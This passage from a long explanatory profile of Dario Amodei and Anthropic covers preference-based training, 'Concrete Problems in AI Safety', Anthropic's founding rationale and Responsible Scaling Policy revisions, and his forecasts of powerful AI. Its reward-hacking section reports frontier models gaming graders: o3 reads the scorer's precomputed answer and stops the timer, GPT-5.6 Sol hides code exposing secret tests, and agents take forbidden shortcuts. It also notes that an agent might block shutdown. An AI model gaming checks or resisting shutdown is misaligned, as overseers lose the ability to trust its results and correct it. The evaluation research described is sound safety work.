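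| Seven Atari video games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most; no success on the first level of Qbert |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Success |
| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Success much of the time; changes of background confused the agent |

People took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison. The tasks with a known score needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the backflip needed less than one hour. People judged under 1% of what the agents did. Nobody knew how to write a reward for a backflip by hand, so the method gave designers a way to train an agent to do one.

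The evidence for the exact comparisons is thinner. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves, rather than contractors, judged the backflip and the other new behaviours. The experiment also produced a reward hack. In one variant, a program with access to the real score replaced the human judges, and the team collected all its judgments at the start of training. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

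AI companies later used the same approach to train their assistants. It works best when a person can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, as with a backflip. A long computer program or a scientific argument is much harder to judge, so a model can be rewarded for work that only appears correct.

### Safe exploration and unfamiliar conditions

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try things whose results it does not know. Safe exploration means doing so without causing serious damage. The cleaning robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

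Engineers usually guard against dangerous mistakes by programming the safe response in advance. For instance, a robot helicopter can have a rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the designers can list the dangers, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expresses doubt that anyone could do so for a power grid. An agent could practise in a simulator first, but no simulator copies the world exactly. It could stay within limits where any mistake is reversible, if somebody knows those limits. Or it could ask a person before each risky step, but it may need to act too often or too fast for people to keep up, and it would have to judge correctly which steps are risky.

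The fifth problem, which the paper calls distributional shift, arises when a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. A cleaning robot trained in a factory may use cleaning agents too harsh for an office. One that has never seen a pet may try to wash one with soap. The danger is greatest when the system gives no sign that it can't handle the new conditions, because nobody knows to check.

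The authors drew here on experience with speech recognisers, which often gave wrong transcripts of noisy speech with high confidence. One remedy they discuss is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the conditions of use:

weight = how common the example is in use ÷ how common it is in training

Suppose 10% of a speech system's training recordings are noisy, but half of those it processes in use will be. Each noisy training recording gets a weight of 5 and each quiet one about 0.56. If only one training recording in a thousand is noisy, its weight rises to 500, and the outcome depends on a handful of recordings. The method also assumes that the same sounds stand for the same words in the new conditions, which the designers cannot test without correct transcripts from those conditions.

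A simpler remedy is to train on many kinds of data. The paper cites Deep Speech 2 as a case where this helped, though the system still did worse on noisy speech than on quiet speech. The authors therefore wanted systems to also estimate their own reliability and respond cautiously, for example by asking for help.

### Omissions and criticism

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers only some of the dangers Amodei now fears. Its definition of accidents excludes misuse, because a criminal's AI tool does what its user wants. Misuse gets one line, as "abuse", in a closing list of related problems that also includes privacy, fairness, security, transparency and the economic effects of AI. The paper touches on job loss only by citing studies of automation. It does not discuss a government or company using AI to seize power, or an AI system seizing power itself, though it mentions that an agent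 might block a person from shutting it down. Amodei and his co-authors say they strongly support work on several of the related problems, so the gaps reflect the paper's scope more than a judgment that the other dangers were small.

Some of the press found the paper comically modest. In *Google scientists are tackling the most dangerous AI out there*, Splinter joked that researchers had identified "our most dire artificial intelligence threat: cleaning robots". The cleaning robot was an illustration, not the paper's subject, but its authors do say little about how bad an accident could be, calling small accidents a "very concrete threat" and larger ones "more difficult to gauge".

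Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, made a more serious criticism of the paper's narrow focus. They compared three of the five problems with real failures and found that the technical fault was seldom the main cause. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and American crash investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe also objected to defining accidents by the designer's intentions, because a company may knowingly build something that benefits it and harms others.

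These are good reasons not to treat the five problems as a full account of AI safety, but they are weaker objections to the paper as a list of research projects, which is what it was meant to be. Safety work can aim to improve either the software or the operator's attention. The car would not have needed an attentive operator if it had recognised the pedestrian, and an attentive operator might have saved her despite the software.

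People who feared superintelligence could object that remedies tested on weak agents may fail on strong ones. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" partly concedes this, noting that a capable agent might see through a trip wire.

Anyone who thought the work premature could also point out that Amodei and his co-authors wrote that the problems might not occur in the "relatively simple systems" of the day, and that Olah called them "minor issues today". But they forecast in 2016 that the problems would grow with the technology. In a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, Sodhani (2018) ranked the paper among the most important on AI safety. There is now enough evidence to check the forecast, at least for reward hacking.

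### Reward hacking in frontier models

By 2025 the behaviour was appearing in the most capable models on sale. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, it asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, returned it, and stopped the timer from measuring how long it took.

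An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on METR's broad set of software tasks. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks the model cheated in every run. METR suspects the difference arose partly because the research tasks let the model read the whole scoring program. The true rates may be higher, since METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other caught.

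The boat in CoastRunners could not know what a race was for, but o3 could often say what its designers wanted and still did something else. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it consistently answered yes. In a test on another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists. This goes beyond the 2016 paper, where most of the remedies are for cases in which the designers failed to express what they wanted.

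A year later, cheating made it difficult to measure a model at all. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. The estimate of its ability then depended on what METR did with such runs:

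| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and it does not give the rate of cheating itself. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI had little reason to welcome this finding, and it also admits in its own documentation that the model cheated and invented research results, as Research & Development World reported.

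In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how often models from several developers hack a task. They gave seven AI agents small data-analysis problems and told them to raise their score on a public test. In one problem, the agent had to predict a number for each of many records. Records from the same source, such as one user or device, appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up the source's usual value instead of learning the general pattern. This shortcut did not work on a hidden test, which contained only new sources. Two AI models then judged whether each agent had hacked the task.

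The judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of cases, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in many of its runs. Adding a rule that warned agents against such shortcuts lowered the average from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked slightly more often with the rule.

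These percentages do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately gave them an opportunity to cheat. Without the added rule, an agent could reasonably consider the lookup good modelling, since it used only the training data. The 54.0% figure is harder to excuse, because the instructions then warned against this. Reward hacking is no longer the minor issue that Olah described, and the agents that tried to hack their grader in OpenAI's July 2026 test are part of the same pattern.

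METR warns that detecting and penalising cheating during training could teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses. It prefers to fix the flaw in the scoring program each time a model finds one. METR applied the same reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol in its 2026 report. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, and said it could become more worried if later models appeared much better behaved.

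## Why he founded a company to build a technology he considers dangerous

By 2020 Amodei expected AI to become very powerful and thought nobody knew how to control it reliably. He left OpenAI with a group of colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they started a company to build the technology themselves, though he could have kept working on the control problem at OpenAI or moved to a university.

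### Leaving OpenAI

In a July 2023 interview, published as Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei explained the departure without criticising anyone. He said that after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group at OpenAI believed two things more strongly than most people there. One was that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end. The other was that scale alone would not give a model good values, so developers also had to work on preventing misalignment. Its members trusted each other and wanted to work together.

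By 2025 he was blaming OpenAI's leaders. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they had largely accepted the scaling hypothesis, but that his group did not think they took seriously the need to build the technology well, although OpenAI had claimed at the start that it would. He declined to give his reasons in detail. In the July 2025 podcast interview that Lichtenberg reported, he said that safety work fails unless a company's leaders are honest and sincere, and that people who work for an insincere leader are "just contributing to something bad". He did not name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

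The three accounts can all be true, but they all come from Amodei, and they became harsher as Anthropic and OpenAI became rivals. Several colleagues left with him, which suggests that the disagreement was more than a personal quarrel but does not show that OpenAI's leaders were insincere.

He offered the Council a different kind of evidence, the later records of the two companies, which he called almost "a side-by-side experiment". It is a poor experiment because the companies have reacted to each other from the start, and Amodei's case for founding Anthropic depends on their doing so.

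### The founding argument

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says he founded Anthropic on the theory that it could reduce the risk from the whole industry's models, as well as its own. Together with what the company published earlier, his reasoning comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other developers will build very capable AI whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. Research on making such systems safe needs access to the most capable models.
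3. A careful company at or near the front can change what its rivals do.
4. So the world runs less risk with Anthropic than without it.

### Whether others would build it anyway

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company might have preferred AI to arrive over centuries but had to prepare for the future it expected. Its own experience suggests that one company's absence would not have stopped the others. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. DeepSeek's arrival among the leading developers supports the same conclusion.

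The premise fits 2020 less well. The few companies that could build frontier models were all American then, so a single government could have regulated them. Anthropic's founders had also helped start the race through their work on scaling laws and GPT-3.

Even if somebody was bound to build the technology, another well-funded competitor could make it arrive sooner. The premise that it was inevitable is a good reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic's absence would have prevented advanced AI, but a weaker reply to someone who thinks a few more years of preparation would have been valuable.

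### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

Anthropic gave four reasons for the second premise in 2023. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Certain safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need convincing evidence of the danger, which Anthropic expected to come only from large models.

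One method that needs a large model is constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed to reduce its reliance on human ratings. Amodei explained to Fortune how it works:

1. The developers write down a set of principles, and the model answers a request.
2. Another copy of the model judges whether the answer follows the principles.
3. Training then changes the model so that its answers follow them more closely.

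A model must understand the principles to be useful as a judge, so researchers would learn little about whether the method works by testing it on a small model.

These reasons show that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not that they have to build and sell them. METR discovered o3's cheating without making a model. But outsiders depend on permission, as METR did for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic adds that somebody also has to put research results into real systems quickly. That is probably easier for a company that makes the systems.

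The case for owning an AI laboratory would be weaker if outsiders could work freely inside one. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI at thezvi, says the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee sees, partly to protect trade secrets.

Safety research can also speed up AI development by making AI more useful. The 2017 method of training from human preferences had this effect when companies adopted it for chatbots. Anthropic acknowledges a long argument over whether the method was "really" safety research, but answers that later safety methods, including constitutional AI, could not have existed without it. That is a fair defence of the research, but the method still sped up AI development.

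### The race to the top

Amodei calls the third premise the "race to the top". He means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting competition push other companies to adopt it. The term does not refer to hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Competitors can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its conduct to attract the best staff. He also expects detailed public analyses of risk to help society oversee the industry.

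His main example is hiring. Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a particular responsible practice. When these candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people pursuing their own interests in a market can produce a public benefit.

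This is believable, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But he doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check the example. "Interested" may also mean anything from changing a policy to giving candidates a better answer in interviews. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what recruits care about.

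There is better evidence that other companies copied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. Within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, according to Anthropic (2026), and some companies have since installed filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks by March 2026.

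Amodei exaggerated a little when he told the Council that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. Anthropic was also not the only influence on them. As Anthropic said around the time of Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety, the idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and the British government was already asking developers for policies of this kind. Anthropic's example probably made the frameworks spread faster, but some companies might have adopted one without it.

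Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed releasing Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to be the one to start a race. The delay did not prevent a race, which began after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thinks that by waiting, Anthropic missed a chance to have the success that ChatGPT had.

OpenAI may not have known about the delay, in which case it had no example to follow. The difference in cost probably matters more. A safety policy costs a company little until it blocks something profitable, whereas holding back a finished product can give the market to a competitor. The race to the top should therefore work best for cheap practices. Amodei's argument depends more on whether it also works for expensive ones, since slowing down is among the most expensive.

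### The effect on speed and the standard Anthropic sets

Amodei concedes part of the main objection to his strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes handling this tension, but its record supports the strategy overall. He also says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

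Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sets off two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a rival that matches this standard is still dangerous, and reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. He points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could set much the same example from second place while doing less to speed up the field.

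Anthropic once seemed closer to that position. In 2023 it said that it had not begun releasing Claude until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, and that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier, and according to the post it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. An impression given in private is hard to verify, but the caution Anthropic expressed in 2023 differs from Amodei's later case for leading.

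Money could explain such a change even if no one was dishonest at the start. In *Anthropic*, a published note on "Core Views", Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all have strong reasons to go faster. That objection has become more serious, given what the founders' shares are now worth. Matuschak also complained that Anthropic had not explained why other laboratories would pay attention to it, which Amodei's account of hiring partly answers.

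The founding argument also assumes that safe AI is possible. In 2023 Anthropic considered three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing safety methods are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. In that case, Anthropic said, its role would be to gather evidence and sound the alarm. It warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, and said it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had enough evidence against it.

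Amodei sounds more certain now. According to Lichtenberg, in July 2025 he called "nonsense" the arguments by some "doomers" that AI cannot be built safely. In November 2026 he wrote that he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In Mowshowitz's view, Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how he would find out in time to stop if he were wrong.

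Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field or how much harm its example has prevented, so the conclusion that its existence lowers the total risk is a judgement. It depends heavily on how hard one expects safety to be. If today's methods are nearly good enough, small improvements across the industry could justify some extra speed, but if they are far from good enough, the lost time probably matters more than those improvements.

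### The charge that he wants to control the industry

Other critics think Amodei exaggerates the danger for his own benefit. In a July 2025 interview that touched on his dispute with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, Amodei described the accusation that he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the whole industry. He called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he had never said anything like it. Anthropic told Fortune that he had called for a national transparency standard that would apply to every AI developer, including Anthropic.

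An Nvidia spokesperson accused Anthropic of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage. In this debate, open-source models are ones that anyone can download and run, so they compete with the models Anthropic sells access to. Andrew Ng has made a similar charge.

Amodei's account of what he believes is the more convincing one. The race to the top is meant to get other companies to build AI safely, which would make no sense if he thought only Anthropic could do it. But his argument for founding Anthropic does require the company to be more careful than its rivals, and they could understandably hear that as a claim to special virtue.

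The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because a rule can favour Anthropic whatever Amodei intends. In 2023 he told Fortune that he strongly supported open-source models while they were small, but worried that within two or three years they would be too hard to keep safe. If he is right, restricting large open-source models would protect the public, and Anthropic's sales would benefit either way. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which a company trying to shut out newcomers would have little reason to want. Nvidia has its own interest, because Anthropic supports export controls that limit where Nvidia can sell its chips.

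### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of the founding argument because it stated in advance what Anthropic would do if safety and competition conflicted. Anthropic (2023) wrote it with help from ARC Evals, the part of the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The policy covers catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on laboratory rules for handling dangerous germs.

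| Level | What the model can do | Protection against theft | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; for example, a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2, in 2023) | Shows early signs of danger, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Against opportunistic attackers | Refusal training, usage rules and a way to report problems |
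| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows a low level of autonomy | Criminals are unlikely to succeed; states need to spend heavily | Experts try to obtain dangerous help and fail; software watches for misuse |
| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined | To be defined |

Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and each time its effective computing power, which takes better training methods into account, grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to give a warning while the model was still at least a factor of six in effective computing power away from real danger. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could then grow fourfold before its next test and still have a margin of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5.

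If a test gave a warning and the security for the next level was not ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already reached that level, the company would lock away its weights, and a group including Amodei would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on the British government's proposals, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. When Anthropic announced the policy, it argued that the prospect of a pause would give it a commercial reason to solve safety problems.

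The promise had limits from the start. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. Anthropic could also loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was close to causing a global catastrophe. But Anthropic said in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

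The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out that it also contained a wider exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

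The policy changed what Anthropic did. The company built programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, in order to meet the ASL-3 standard it put into effect in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users.

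### The 2026 revision

Amodei told the Council in 2025 that Anthropic's commitments had held up "pretty well" so far, "fingers crossed". On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the general commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but made stronger ones, such as security good enough to stop most attempts by foreign states to steal a model, recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not promise to follow these recommendations alone.

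Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went on, Anthropic argued, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models now passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, and slower studies gave ambiguous results. It could no longer make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest level of security, meant to withstand the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

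Version 3.0 does contain some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their measures, with a delay if necessary |
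| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Roughly, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of a large, leading research team in a field that matters for international security, such as AI itself. The table also leaves out the situation Anthropic says it is worried about, a close race against a careless rival, and the company makes no promise to delay in that case.

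Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later changed their minds. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had always doubted Anthropic would pause. They also accept that the old rule gave the company a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have had such serious consequences. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break.

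They also welcome the regular Risk Reports that replaced the old rule. These reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. No other frontier developer was doing this in a structured way in March 2026. The weakness is that Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review only in narrow circumstances. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy.

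The revision is consistent with the founding argument. If Anthropic does good only while it is near the front, it has a reason not to fall behind. But the same reasoning could justify continuing at almost any level of danger, as long as some competitor seems worse. The 2023 policy guarded against that by tying Anthropic's conduct to the danger of its own models. Amodei has said he would stop if he no longer thought AI could be made safe, but that assurance now depends much more on his own judgement.

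The case also shows that, by early 2026, the race to the top had led rivals to copy the framework, but Anthropic did not trust them to match a pause. Williams and Freund argue that a company in this position should, by its own logic, push harder for laws that bind everyone. In November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for such a law, and Anthropic delayed some of its own training.

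## "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei's reasons for founding Anthropic depend on how capable he expects AI to become. In his October 2024 essay about the good AI could do, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined what he calls powerful AI and summed it up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He had said little about AI's benefits until then because he thought market forces would bring many of them anyway, whereas the risks depended on what people did. He also worried that praise for AI from an AI company would sound like propaganda.

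### What counts as powerful AI

The definition has five main parts:

- Ability: the system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- Tools: it can do whatever a person can do at a computer, including ordering materials and giving people instructions, and it does this better than the most capable humans. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment.
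- Independence: it takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them alone, asking questions when necessary, as a good employee would.
- Copies: the computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together.
- Speed: each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or equipment may hold it back.

The speed estimate is based on models that existed in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20.

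Most people in the field would call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI). Amodei dislikes the term because he finds it imprecise and full of hype and science fiction associations. He also thinks it is dangerous to talk about technical goals in religious terms, as if AI companies were leading people to salvation. His own definition is easier to check, since an observer can see whether a model has proved a theorem or worked alone for a week. It still leaves room for argument, because Nobel laureates are usually outstanding in one field and he does not say how many fields make up "most".

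### How much labour the phrase implies

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives a rough idea of the labour involved:

labour = number of copies × speed relative to a person

One million copies do the work of 10 million people at 10 times human speed, or 100 million at 100 times. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so running the copies around the clock multiplies this by about 4.4. They are then equivalent to 44 million to 440 million full-time workers, each more capable than a Nobel laureate.

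That product greatly overstates what they could achieve. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and scientists spend four of those years thinking and planning and the other six waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. Geniuses who think 100 times faster finish the thinking in about two weeks, then wait six years like everyone else. Engineers calculate this effect with Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned to Patel when they discussed programming:

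speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the time that AI can shorten and s is how many times faster AI does that part. With p = 0.4 and s = 100, the whole project goes only 1.66 times faster and takes 6.04 years. With s = 10, it takes 6.4 years. Going from the bottom to the top of Amodei's speed range therefore saves about four months.

Extra copies help more than extra speed, because they can work on other drugs during the same six years. But each project needs its own laboratory and patients. Copies of one model also share the same knowledge and probably many of the same mistakes, so the millionth copy would add less than the millionth human scientist would. Amodei partly allows for this by suggesting that developers could train groups of copies for different tasks.

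### What slows down a genius

Amodei rejects two extreme views of what the country could do. One is that it would transform the world within days, because each advance in intelligence would lead to the next. The other is that it would add very little, because data and society limit progress more than a lack of intelligence does. He takes his approach to the middle ground from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots are of little use. He suggests similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

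| What runs short | His example | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Time for things to happen | Animal experiments take months, human ones often years | Find ways to learn from cells what now requires live animals |
| Data | Particle physicists have many theories but few measurements to choose between them | Speed up the building of a bigger accelerator |
| Predictability | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies pulling on each other | See only slightly further ahead |
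| Permission | Rules for clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Improve the trial system, within ethical limits |
| Room within the laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Chaos is the least obvious of these limits. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

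Amodei expects these shortages to hold the country back most at the start. Over time it would find ways around many of them, though never around physical laws. This framework seems sensible, but getting a number from it requires estimating how quickly the workarounds would appear, which will differ between fields like mathematics and medicine.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's most detailed estimate is about biology. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in the field. Many are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

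His evidence comes from how past discoveries were made. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects also tend to be small and neglected, so money alone does not explain their success. Most of the discoveries do not depend on each other, which means many teams could work on them at once.

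Amodei's headline estimate is 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, based on a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in the same period but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes time.

The arithmetic holds only if the rest of biology speeds up along with the major discoveries. If those discoveries drove half of progress and the other half continued at its old pace, overall progress would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast as it is now. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, and five years only about 27. Amodei argues that everything else mostly follows from the major discoveries. That is reasonable for laboratory techniques, but less so for the slow work of testing drugs in patients.

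He lists what a compressed century might bring, though he admits he used no rigorous method to compile the list. It includes treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Some of the items go further than the trends he cites. He writes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year, and that this pace would eliminate most cancer this century. A 2% annual decline would cut death rates by 87% in a hundred years, but the cut of 95% or more that he thinks possible would take nearly 150.

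His comparison for lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so he calls another doubling "on trend". As he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. That let more people reach ages that others already reached, whereas living to 150 would require slowing ageing. He has some separate evidence that this is possible, since certain drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

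Amodei makes the same kind of forecast for neuroscience, a field he worked in as a student, and expects cures for most mental illness. He is less confident that AI will improve government, and says some of his ideas there may be "unrealistically utopian".

### Whether biology can move that fast

Many biologists doubt that AI will do more than analyse their data, and analysis cannot fix a bad experiment. Amodei replies that by powerful AI he means a virtual biologist that chooses the experiments, invents the measuring tools and directs people or robots, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. This answers the objection if AI reaches the level he describes, so the disagreement is about whether it will.

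The economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias have raised the concern that social obstacles limit progress more than a shortage of intelligence does. Amodei does not think this is crazy, but he argues that medicine has a better record than most technologies because people generally use a new drug once it exists. He also blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, since researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. In 2024 he assumed an effective drug would take about a year.

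Amodei has since put more weight on slow drug approval as an obstacle. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the American or European approval process, and warns that AI will "jam or overload" the system without reforms. At that pace, if AI designed a drug two years after the country of geniuses appeared, patients would get it in year nine or ten. That would leave no time for the "few tries" that his 2024 estimate allows.

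Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of a drug's toxicity and best dose in place of some experiments. He also suggests using existing data in place of some of a trial's control patients. These changes might work, but they make the forecast depend on governments as well as AI.

A cure also has to reach people, so a disease may persist for decades after scientists can cure it in the laboratory. Amodei told Patel that getting COVID vaccines to everyone took a year and a half, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio some 50 years after a vaccine became available, though he considers polio the hardest case.

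People who expect AI to advance faster make the opposite complaint, that AI capable of building better AI would not stay at the level of a Nobel laureate for a decade. Amodei expects AI to improve itself this way, but thinks the effect on other sciences will be smaller than it sounds, because smarter scientists still have to wait for experiments. This reply is convincing for drug trials but less so for mathematics and software, where there is little to wait for.

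### Learning on the job

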